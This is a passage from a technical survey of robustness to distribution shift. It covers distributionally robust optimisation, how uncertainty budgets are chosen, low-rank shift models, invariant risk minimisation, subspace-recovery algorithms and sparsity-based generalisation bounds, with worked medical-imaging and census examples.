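Here $Z$ is a case drawn from $P$, $Z'$ is the case it turns into, and $\pi$ is a plan that matches the two so that $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. A common choice is to give changes of label an infinite penalty, so that only inputs move.

Now suppose that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. For any plan $\pi$,

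$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Z')-\ell(Z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|Z'-Z\|,$$

and choosing the cheapest plan gives

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L\,W(P,Q).$$

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* where the loss rises by exactly $L$ times the distance that the data moved. A decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1-xz|$ on a data point $z$, and every training point is at $z=1$. The best decision is $x=1$, with loss 0. If every deployment point is at $z=a$, the loss of that decision is $|1-a|$, which is also the distance that the data moved (here $L=1$).

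The 0-or-1 loss isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so one either uses a smoother loss or works out directly which cases can be flipped with the least movement. Suppose that 10% of films are correctly classified but lie an average distance of 0.1 from the boundary. Moving all of them across raises the error rate from 5% to 15%, yet the average distance moved over the whole population is only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ per film. Unlike the earlier per-input adversary, which could move every film a little, this one can move a few films a long way, as long as the average stays within the budget.

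To compute the worst case for a general loss, one replaces the budget by a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance:

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\rho}R_Q(f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-Z\|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

This replaces the search over all distributions with a separate search for each training case, to find the point where the loss minus a penalty for moving away from that case is highest. It is very similar to adversarial training, except that it penalizes distance instead of setting a hard limit on it.

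### The objection that DRO changes nothing

Hu and colleagues prove that, with f-divergences, training against a shifted distribution often produces the same classifier as ordinary training. Their argument for the 0-or-1 loss is as follows.

1. What counts at deployment is the error rate, so every error is equally costly.
2. The adversary can choose the weight of each case independently of all other cases. It therefore puts the same extra weight on every error, no matter where the errors are.
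3. The worst error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it. At a chi-squared budget of 1, a classifier with 5% error has a worst case of 27%, and one with 6% error has a worst case of 30%.
4. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error is therefore the one with the lowest error on the training distribution (unless every candidate's worst case is 100%).

Networks train on a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because the 0-or-1 loss has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues have two further results for this case. The first is that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, some solution of the DRO problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They admit that these assumptions are strong. The second is that, with finite data and a limited model with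 a single output, ordinary training with some steeper loss could also converge to any solution that DRO training converges to. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, so it mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

The objection applies to DRO as a way to train classifiers. The guarantee still holds, since 27% is still a correct limit for the classifier with 5% error. The objection also doesn't apply to regression, where people usually train and test with the same loss. A steeper loss can then give real robustness, although outliers remain a danger.

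Zhai reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and exactly one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label perfectly. Weighting the examples differently therefore changes the path of training but not its endpoint, provided that the weights converge and all stay positive. This also holds approximately for very wide neural networks. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO (which reweights predefined groups) all converged to the same parameters. Regularisation changed this only when it was strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data.

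### Restricting the adversary

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately, so they require it to weight whole groups instead. The user supplies the groups, for example by class or by data source. For moderate budgets, the chi-squared formula keeps the same form, but the variance is now that of the error rate between groups.

Restricting the adversary to reweighting groups can change which classifier has the lower worst-case error. Suppose there are two groups, and classifier A makes all its errors in the one with a 20% share, where its error rate is 25%, for an overall error of 5%. Classifier B has 6% error in both groups. With a budget of 1, an unrestricted adversary can raise A's error to 27% and B's to 30%, so A looks better. With the same budget, an adversary who can only reweight the groups can raise A's error to 15% but leaves B's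 at 6%, so B looks better.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL budget of 0.5 and treating the classes as groups. On one called "adult", the three training methods had these error rates:

| Training method | Ordinary error | Worst error when class proportions shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Unrestricted DRO | 15.4% | 30.4% |
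| DRO over classes | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Unrestricted DRO gave almost the same results as ordinary training, as the theory suggests. The restricted version improved the worst case on seven of the eight datasets and made no difference on the other, but it usually lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat. Because testing and training used the same groups and the same budget, these results show only that the method works when the user has guessed the shift correctly.

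### Is the worst distribution plausible?

Even a correct guarantee can be too pessimistic to use. The X-ray study offers a shift of known size to compare with, the fall in prevalence from 34.2% at Mount Sinai to 1.2% at the NIH. If nothing else had differed, the chi-squared divergence of the NIH distribution from the Mount Sinai one would be

$$\frac{(0.342-0.012)^2}{0.342\times0.658}\approx0.48.$$

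For a hypothetical classifier with 5% error at Mount Sinai, a budget of 0.48 allows an error rate of 20%. But a change in prevalence can't raise the error rate nearly that much. If the classifier is equally likely to be wrong about sick and healthy patients, its error rate stays at 5%. Even if all its errors are on healthy patients, who are more common at the NIH, the error rate only rises to 7.5%. For it to reach 20%, misclassified films of every kind would have to become four times as common, and it's hard to think why a hospital's patients would differ in that way.

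Transport balls have the same weakness. A scanner that brightens every pixel by 10/255 moves a film of 224 by 224 pixels a Euclidean distance of 8.8. The linear detector from the previous section has weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, which gives its logistic loss a Lipschitz constant of 2.24, so the bound allows the average loss to rise by up to 19.7. But if half the weights are positive and half negative, the brightening cancels out and no score changes (ignoring pixels that were already white). The bound depends on how far the films moved but not on the direction. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) criticises balls in general for describing the size of a shift without modelling how it arises.

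*Language for Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 set of lecture slides, reports that DRO gave no significant improvement over ordinary training on shifts in real tabular data. On an income-prediction task, DRO's worst-case distribution was too conservative compared with the actual target distributions.

Some of the pessimism comes from bad data. Zhai trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and chi-squared DRO both did worse than ordinary training, on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. When he removed 1,000 examples on which ordinarily trained models had a high loss, both DRO methods became stable and beat ordinary training. An adversary who looks for high losses will find wrongly recorded cases as readily as neglected patients. Some of the removed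 examples may have been difficult rather than wrongly recorded, so the experiment doesn't prove that recording errors were the whole cause.

### The worst case as a diagnostic

Another reply is to use the worst case to measure a model's stability rather than to predict how the data will change. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reverses the DRO question by fixing an unacceptable level of risk and computing the smallest change in the data that would produce it. A model is more stable if it takes a larger change to reach that risk, and nobody has to guess a limit on the size of the shift beforehand.

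With reweighting alone, one can read the answer off the chi-squared formula. A classifier with 5% error reaches 30% at a budget of $(0.30-0.05)^2/0.0475\approx1.3$. This would rank classifiers by their ordinary error rate again, for the reason that Hu and colleagues gave. Blanchet and colleagues avoid that by letting the adversary move cases and reweight them at the same time. Turning an input $x$ into $x'$ and giving it weight $r$ costs

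$$\theta_1\,r\,\|x'-x\|^2+\theta_2\,\psi(r),$$

while changing a label costs infinitely much. An infinite $\theta_1$ forbids movement and an infinite $\theta_2$ forbids reweighting. With both finite, a classifier whose correct answers lie far from the decision boundary counts as more stable than one with the same error rate whose correct answers lie close to it.

The first example uses 200 artificial points in two classes and a logistic regression whose loss had to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Reweighting alone put very large weights on a few points near the boundary, while movement alone required moving many points a long way. Combining the two required only moderate changes of both kinds, which makes the bad case more believable.

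Blanchet and colleagues applied the result to a small neural network that they trained on 2,000 Californians from the American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network was right 82% of the time. Using another 2,000 people, they estimated how large a change in each feature alone would raise the error rate to 40%. The indicator for "American Indian" was among the five most sensitive features, both for the network and for a logistic regression with 83% accuracy, so they checked accuracy by race. The network was right only 72% of the time in the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training improved accuracy in that group more when it perturbed only the "American Indian" indicator than when it perturbed all the racial features.

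The diagnostic was useful here because it suggested something to check with ordinary data. The score depends on the choice of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which can change which model looks best. In the same income task, a network trained against moved inputs was more stable when movement was lightly penalised, and one trained to emphasise high-loss cases was more stable when reweighting was lightly penalised. Liu (2025) reports in *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts* that the ranking of eight open language models from the Llama 2 generation also changed with the mix of perturbations and with the error threshold. Mistral 7B was very stable at answering harmless questions but much less so at refusing harmful ones.

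### Choosing the budget

A guarantee or a training run still requires a choice of budget, which sets the size of the ball. The classical rule makes the ball just large enough to contain the distribution that the training sample came from. Li and colleagues point out that most such results need the budget to shrink to zero as the sample grows, so they protect against an unlucky sample but not against a change of hospital. The required Wasserstein budget also shrinks very slowly when the data have many dimensions $d$, in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples. For a 15-dimensional representation, going from one example to a million reduces it by a factor of only 2.5.

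Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss at deployment over the best possible decision there. Two terms in their bound depend on the budget. One is $L$ times the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, which falls to zero once the ball is large enough to reach that distribution. The other is the extra loss from being cautious, which rises with the budget. If the size of the coming shift is known but its direction isn't, they advise setting the budget equal to that size.

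Their example with $z=1$ shows that this needn't help. With a budget $\rho$ below 1, the two terms sum to the larger of $|a-1|$ and $\rho$. Ordinary training already has a bound of $|a-1|$, and DRO picks the same decision. Li and colleagues find that a related method, robust satisficing, can have the better bound when the direction of the shift is known but its size is badly underestimated. The user chooses a tolerable loss, and the method minimises how fast the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away.

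Several papers from 2026 try to get the budget from data:

- When there are several sources, one can measure how much they differ. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* puts a ball around each source. In two of its experiments, the paper sets each radius to at least the distance from that source to a kind of average of all of them, which ensures that the balls overlap. Whether a new site falls inside the overlap is another matter.
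- Past forecasts give a record of how wrong the model tends to be. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of the forecast errors expected under current conditions. One penalty in training keeps the radius from growing without need, and another keeps it from collapsing.
- A single radius may be too crude. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) uses a vector of radii, and looks for the smallest that contain the true distribution with a stated confidence.

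A better-shaped set can also need a smaller budget. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts from a model that predicts a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, such as the number of power outages. For each held-out case, the method computes the probability that the model gave to an outcome no higher than the actual one. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the model predicts too low, and the method shifts every distribution in the ball upwards. The budget then has to cover only the error in estimating this correction and in approximating the distribution with a finite number of scenarios. In simulations and a power-outage application, the resulting decisions were closer to the best possible ones than those of standard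 Wasserstein DRO. The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases come from the distribution one wants to cover, so a hospital would need labelled cases of its own before it could use the method to prepare for a shift.

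## Low-rank shift: change confined to a few directions of a representation

Unlike a transport ball, the low-rank model restricts the direction of a shift. It assumes that environments differ in only a few ways, such as film exposure and patient position, and that each difference moves the representation along a fixed line.

### The definition

Let $m_P$ be the mean of the representation $\phi(X)$ in the training data and $m_e$ its mean in environment $e$. Subtract the training mean from each of the others and stack the differences in a matrix with one row per environment:

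$$M=\begin{pmatrix}(m_1-m_P)^\top\\ \vdots\\ (m_E-m_P)^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shift has low rank if the rank $k$ of $M$ is much smaller than $d$. The shift subspace $U$ consists of all linear combinations of the rows of $M$.

For example, suppose a representation has four features, and their means in four hospitals differ from the training means by $(1,1,0,0)$, $(0,2,2,0)$, $(1,2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,-1,0)$. The third shift is the first plus half the second, and the fourth is three times the first minus half the second, so the matrix of shifts has rank two. The means of the first three features change, but $\phi_1-\phi_2+\phi_3$ has the same mean in every hospital. A linear predictor built from this combination and the fourth feature would therefore have the same average score in every hospital.

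Because of sampling error, estimated means never fit a subspace exactly. With 15 independent features of variance 1, the mean of 1,000 films is typically about $\sqrt{15/1000}\approx0.12$ from the true mean, and with 2,304 such features it is about 1.5 away. An analyst therefore counts only the directions along which the rows of $M$ extend clearly further than this error.

Equal means don't guarantee equal error rates, so a guarantee needs a stronger condition. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that removes the part of a vector lying in $U$. The low-rank shift set contains every $Q$ under which $\Pi\phi(X)$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution as under $P$. If a predictor $f$ uses only $\Pi\phi(X)$, its loss depends on nothing else, and so

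$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)\quad\text{for every }Q\text{ in the set}.$$

A training error of 2% stays at 2% however far the representation moves along $U$. (The training error may be higher than that of a predictor that uses everything, since $U$ can carry information about the label.)

When labels are available, it is usually better to compute the means separately for each label. If only the prevalence of pneumonia changes, from 34.2% to 1.2%, the overall mean moves by 0.33 times the difference between the average film with pneumonia and the average film without it. This puts the direction most useful for diagnosis into $U$, and a predictor that ignored $U$ would lose it. A shift can also leave the overall means unchanged. For example, a scanner artefact might occur with pneumonia in one hospital and with its absence in another. If half the patients are sick in both hospitals, the overall means may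 agree even though the means for sick patients differ.

### Changes in covariance and in the mix of cases

A shift can leave every mean in place and still have low rank. Suppose exposure varies more from film to film at the new hospital, which adds random movement of variance 4 along a direction $u$ of length 1. The covariance matrix then changes by

$$\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P=4\,uu^\top.$$

With 15 features, this can alter all 225 entries of the matrix, but the change has rank one. In general, the covariance form of the assumption requires $\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P$ to have rank $k$.

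In a third form, the density ratio between the two distributions, which is used for reweighting, depends on the input only through $k$ features or $k$ combinations of features. The distribution of everything else, given those $k$ quantities, stays the same. For example, if only the age mix of the patients changes, the ratio depends on age alone.

These forms overlap but aren't equivalent. For example, two features might be jointly normal, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. If a scanner adds 1 to the first feature of every film, the second doesn't change. If a change in the mix of patients raises the first feature's mean by 1, and the density ratio depends only on that feature, the second feature's mean also rises by 0.5. The mean shift still has rank one, but its direction isn't along the first feature alone. The reweighting form also can't produce inputs that never occurred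 in training, a limit it shares with f-divergence balls.

### Why the subspace has to come first

Any single mean shift, including one chosen by an adversary, has rank one, because a matrix with one row cannot have a higher rank. Against the linear pneumonia detector with weights $w$, the worst change is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for a film with pneumonia and $+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for a film without it, so even attacks on thousands of separate films are all multiples of the vector $\mathrm{sign}(w)$.

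An adversary picks a new direction whenever the designer retrains the detector, but the shift caused by a hospital's scanner doesn't depend on retraining. The low-rank assumption is therefore meaningful only if $U$ is fixed before anyone chooses the predictor and stays the same in later deployments.

One can test this by estimating $U$ from some hospitals and then measuring how much of the shift at another hospital lies inside it:

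$$\text{share}=\frac{\|(I-\Pi)(m_{\text{new}}-m_P)\|_2^2}{\|m_{\text{new}}-m_P\|_2^2}.$$

A shift in a random direction would have an average share of $k/d$, which is 13% for two directions out of 15. A share near 100% at several new hospitals would therefore be good evidence for the model, much stronger than a low rank among a handful of hospitals. The X-ray study covers three hospital systems, so the differences between their means have rank at most two whatever the shift was.

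### Assumptions that look similar

Low-rank data are often confused with low-rank shift. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) studies linear models that remove noise from data or make predictions from noisy inputs. It assumes that the clean training and test inputs all lie in one subspace of $r$ dimensions. For example, a model might be trained mostly on pictures of German shepherds and collies and then used on pomeranians and poodles. The test data can be anything within the subspace, provided the training data cover all its directions. The shift then has rank at most $r$, but removing the subspace would remove the clean inputs along with the shift. Conversely, data from several hospitals can fill all $d$ dimensions even if the hospitals differ along only one of them.

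If the subspace that contains the inputs rotates between training and deployment, the training data no longer cover it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests this with transformers that learn a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Their error barely changed at small shift angles but rose sharply past 45 degrees. The paper attributes this pattern to its use of features that have no variation in some directions.

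One might hope that low-rank data would at least make shift less costly. A September 2026 result on diffusion models shows that they need not. These models generate data by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise. What they learn is the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, let an adversary move the data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and ask how well a model trained on $n$ examples can estimate the score of the shifted distribution. For noise times from a small $t_0$ to $T$, the best achievable error is of the order of

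$$\frac{1}{T-t_0}\left(\frac{t_0^{-d/2}}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{t_0}\right).$$

More data reduce only the first term in the brackets. If the training data lie in an unknown subspace of $k\ge2$ dimensions, $k$ replaces $d$ in the first term, but the second term, which depends on the size of the shift, stays the same. With $t_0=0.005$, going from ten dimensions to two shrinks the factor $t_0^{-d/2}$ from about $3\times10^{11}$ to 200.

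This is partly because Luo and colleagues restrict the training data to a subspace but allow the shift to move data out of it. But their lower bound already holds for data on a line, so confining the shift to one known direction wouldn't lower the order of the bound either. A diffusion model has to reproduce the whole distribution, including the part along $U$, which a classifier can ignore. Low-rank shift therefore helps only in tasks where the model can ignore some directions.

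The low-rank object can also be a set of weights. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that each have their own regression weight vector, with all the vectors in a shared $k$-dimensional subspace. The labelling rule can change completely from one task to the next, which is concept shift. The learner can estimate the subspace from the old tasks' data but not the new weights, so it still needs labelled data from the new task, though less than it would without the subspace.

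Their experiments with CLIP features show this difference. Without any labels from the task, CLIP detected tumours in images of lymph nodes with 51.2% accuracy, which is about chance. A linear classifier trained on the same features with labels reached 83.5%. On satellite images in 62 classes, accuracy rose from 1.64% to 42.1%. The features were evidently good, but no predictor fixed in advance could have used them. The low-rank assumption, by contrast, is meant to let an existing predictor keep working without new labels.

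Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, adds a low-rank matrix to some of a network's weight matrices. It changes the model and does not describe how deployment data differ from training data.

Sparse shift is the model most similar to low-rank shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) defines sparse joint shift as a change in the labels and at most $m$ features that does not alter the distribution of the other features given those features and the label. Equivalently, the density ratio depends only on the label and those $m$ features. In the paper's example, the rate at which customers leave a company rises in some American states and falls in others, but among customers with the same outcome in the same state, the other features have the same distribution as before.

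Unlabelled deployment data can fully determine such a shift if the unshifted features differ enough between labels. Chen and colleagues formalise this as a linear independence condition, which can fail once $m$ exceeds half the number of features. However, whether a shift is sparse depends on the choice of features. Rotating the representation can turn a shift in one feature into a shift in all of them, but the rank stays at one.

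### How many environments reveal the subspace

The means of $E$ environments differ from one another along at most $E-1$ directions, because their differences from the average of all $E$ means sum to zero. Learning $k$ directions from means therefore takes at least $k+1$ environments, however many examples each one has. With films from only two hospitals, for example, the means can identify at most one direction.

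The same number limits a well-known method that never computes a subspace. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $\beta$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(\beta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{b}R_e(b\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every }e.$$

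Features whose relation to the label changes between hospitals should violate the constraint. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested this idea in a simple model with unlimited data from every environment. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Invariant features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment, and $k$ environmental features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. The learner sees only a fixed mixture of all the features.

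When the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only invariant features if $E>k$, apart from degenerate cases. If $E\le k$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training risk, so IRM does not recover the invariant predictor.

An example with two hospitals and $k=2$ shows how this happens. All features have variance 1, and both labels are equally common. One invariant feature $z_c$ has mean $y$. The two environmental features have mean $y\,(2,0)$ at the first hospital and $y\,(0,2)$ at the second. Each is useful at only one hospital, but their sum has mean $2y$ at both. Predicting the label from the sign of $z_c$ plus this sum is optimal at both hospitals among classifiers that use only those two quantities. Its accuracy is 96%, compared with 84% for $z_c$ alone.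 At a third hospital, where the environmental features have mean $y\,(-1,-1)$, its accuracy falls to 28%, while $z_c$ alone still achieves 84%.

If the training data had included the third hospital, no combination of the two environmental features could have looked the same at all three. In general, a misleading direction $p$ must satisfy one equation per environment, $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2c$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the environmental features and $c$ is any constant. These $E$ equations in $k+1$ unknowns leave $k+1-E$ dimensions of solutions, so each new environment removes one dimension.

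Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more environmental features than environments, which would make $E>k$ unlikely. This counts against both IRM and the hope that $k$ is small. They also show that $E>k$ is not enough when the mixture is non-linear. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, one version of it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training examples in a million, so the difference barely changes IRM's penalty, the practical substitute for its constraint. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, this predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every example. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

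Adding environments doesn't fix every failure of IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a case in which two environments are enough to determine the invariant predictors, but a restricted form of IRM still fails.

### Computing the subspace directly

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, replace IRM's difficult optimisation with ordinary linear algebra. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

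1. For each environment, compute the mean representation of the examples with label $+1$.
2. Stack these means in a matrix and subtract their average from every row.
3. Find the directions in which the rows do not vary, using principal component analysis.
4. Project all the training data onto those directions and fit a linear classifier there.

In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, only the environmental features make the rows differ. If $E>k$ and no environmental mean is a weighted average of the others (negative weights included), step 3 removes exactly the environmental directions and step 4 gives the best invariant predictor. With only the first two hospitals of the example, the means are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so ISR-Mean removes the direction of their difference, $(-2,2)$. It keeps $(1,1)$, the same misleading sum on which IRM fails.

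Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses the covariance form of low-rank shift. If the environmental features have variance $\sigma_1^2$ in one environment and $\sigma_2^2$ in another, the covariance matrices for label $+1$ differ by

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

where the $k$ columns of $B$ span the shift subspace. Two environments are then enough for any $k$. This relies on the variance changing in all $k$ directions at once. If the second hospital differed in the variability of exposure but not of position, the two covariance matrices would reveal only exposure.

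Having several classes can also reduce the number of environments needed, since each class has its own mean. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), a longer treatment of the same approach, proves that about $k/C+1$ environments are enough with $C$ classes. With $k=10$ directions and $C=5$ classes, three environments are enough instead of eleven. Regression again requires $k+1$ environments.

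Wang and colleagues first tested the algorithms on artificial data with five invariant and five environmental features and 10,000 examples per environment. As the theory predicts, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two environments when the variances differed.

They then applied the algorithms to the last hidden layer of trained networks, replacing only the final classifier. Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The background is the environment. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the environment is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and the environment is whether the second contains a negation. The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and environment.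 Group DRO uses these combinations as its groups.

| Dataset | Original training | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 62.93% | 76.10% | 82.46% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.79% | 90.42% | 91.00% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 46.39% | 55.39% | 79.73% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.22% | 90.95% | 90.38% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.95% | 72.60% | 74.21% |
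| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78.43% | 78.95% | 78.91% |

The gains in worst-group accuracy after ordinary training are large, though on CelebA the 33-point gain from ISR-Cov came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.12% to 90.12%. The algorithms added little after group DRO, and on Waterbirds ISR-Mean slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. Group DRO alone also beat either algorithm applied to an ordinarily trained network, but it requires an environment label for every training example. With labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds images, ISR-Mean still achieved 73.4% worst-group accuracy.

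On CLIP features, the order of the two algorithms reversed. In the worst Waterbirds group, ISR-Mean was right 71.75% of the time and ISR-Cov 55.76%, compared with 52.96% for an ordinary linear classifier. The features of a real network don't follow the linear normal model, so we can't use the theory to predict which algorithm will work better on them.

Each of these datasets has two environments, so the difference between a class's two means gives only one direction. The test images have the same two kinds of background as the training images, but in different combinations with the labels. The experiments therefore show that removing a known nuisance direction helps, but not that a subspace learned from some environments covers the shift in a new one.

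Another approach splits the classifier instead of the features. In *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020) change only the final linear layer of a network. During training, this layer has a common component, meant to work in every environment, and a component specific to the training environments. They train the two jointly so that the specific component can absorb patterns that hold in only some environments, then discard it and keep the common component. They report that this matches or beats earlier methods on new environments. They also checked the separation on rotated images of handwritten digits, where it is clear how the environments differ.

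### Rank in the features of a large model

Whether real shifts have low rank is an empirical question. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) measured how a language model's 2,304-dimensional internal states change on 1,000 fixed examples when its prompt changes. Different ways of adapting the prompt all produced a large mean shift, which has rank one for each prompt. The variation that remained after subtracting the mean had an effective rank between 476 and 573, out of a possible 999. Effective rank counts directions roughly in proportion to how much variation they carry. Padding the prompt, which did not improve performance on the task, gave an effective rank of 500.

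A wide remainder doesn't contradict the mean form of low-rank shift, which describes only how the means move, and the examples would differ from one another under any prompt. Comparing the directions in which different adaptations move the same example is more informative. The average cosine between these directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.327 for GEPA, an automatic method of rewriting prompts, and a prompt-based method; 0.238 for the prompt-based method and a prefix-based one; and 0.011 for GEPA and the prefix-based one. On these figures, a direction learned from one adaptation would cover little of the movement under another.

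This is evidence against the idea that changes of prompt all fall in the same small subspace. Changes of hospital may do so, because the same few physical causes, such as the make of the scanner, recur across hospitals.

### The mirror assumption: a predictor that uses few features

The low-rank model restricts the shift and lets the labelling rule use any of the other directions. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead restrict the labelling rule, assuming that the correct one depends on few features, and let all other features change arbitrarily.

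One example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The data don't rule out a classifier that swaps its answers when that pixel is yellow. But such a classifier depends on an additional feature, so a preference for rules with few features excludes it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946 with the word "grue", which in one version means green until a certain date and blue afterwards. All the evidence that emeralds are green equally supports the claim that they are grue, but grue depends on the date as well as the stone.

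For the formal version, suppose that a rule $f$ assigns the labels both before and after the shift and uses at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $\delta$ be the permitted chance of an unlucky sample and $v$ the VC dimension of the rules one can build on $k$ features, a standard measure of how flexible they are. After about

$$\frac{v+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples, up to a constant factor, every rule $h$ that uses at most $k$ features and fits the training data perfectly has deployment error at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for every deployment distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features used by $f$ or $h$.

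This holds because whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that either of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution before and after the shift, the probability of disagreement is also the same, so the usual bound for training data still applies.

The theorem's condition applies to the features that $h$ uses as well as those that $f$ uses. In the earlier example of the children's films, one possible world had the labels reversed for every child. If $f$ depends only on a shadow in the lung and the learner considers only rules with one feature, it can't pick a rule that combines the shadow with the patient's age. The theorem then covers children, provided that the shadow is as common among them as among adults. If the learner allows two features, it may pick the combined rule, which fits the adults equally well. The theorem would then require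 the distribution of age to stay the same, but it differs between adults and children, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Searching for the right features requires few extra examples. With $k=3$, the term $k\log n$ in the bound rises only from 8 to 32 as the number of features goes from 15 to 50,176, the number of pixels in a film. But a network's representation has no natural set of axes, so Aaronson and colleagues also treat rules of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where $W$ projects onto $k$ arbitrary directions. The distribution then needs to stay the same only in the subspace spanned by the directions that $f$ and $h$ use. Their bound on the number of examples now contains $kn$, which is about 150,000 for the film, and linear growth in $n$ is unavoidable. The function $g$ also needs restrictions, because if it is a square wave, these rules can produce every possible labelling of arbitrarily many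 points even when $k=1$, and no finite sample is enough.

The features in use need not keep exactly the same distribution. A weaker condition is that any event involving them with deployment probability at least $\varepsilon$ has a training probability at least $r$ times as large. If no rule fits the labels perfectly, the deployment error of the rule that fits the training data best is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon.$$

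Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and $\lambda$ is the same quantity as $\lambda^*$ in the earlier domain-adaptation bound, so estimating it requires labels from deployment.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea by using 2024 census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They trained logistic regressions on 81,451 Californians and tested them on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many of them each model used. Each accuracy below is the average of the accuracies for the two income groups.

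| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% |

Between 102 and 702 columns, accuracy in California hardly changed while accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 points. Someone with only the Californian data would have had little warning of this drop, but would have favoured the model with 449 columns, which was only 0.6 points worse in Texas than the best one.

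The larger models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association, not a test of their theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses. Part of the drop may come from how they prepared the data. Categories that occur only in California became columns that are always zero in Texas, so any weight a model gives them is useless there.

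## Low-rank targets: predicting combinations not seen in training

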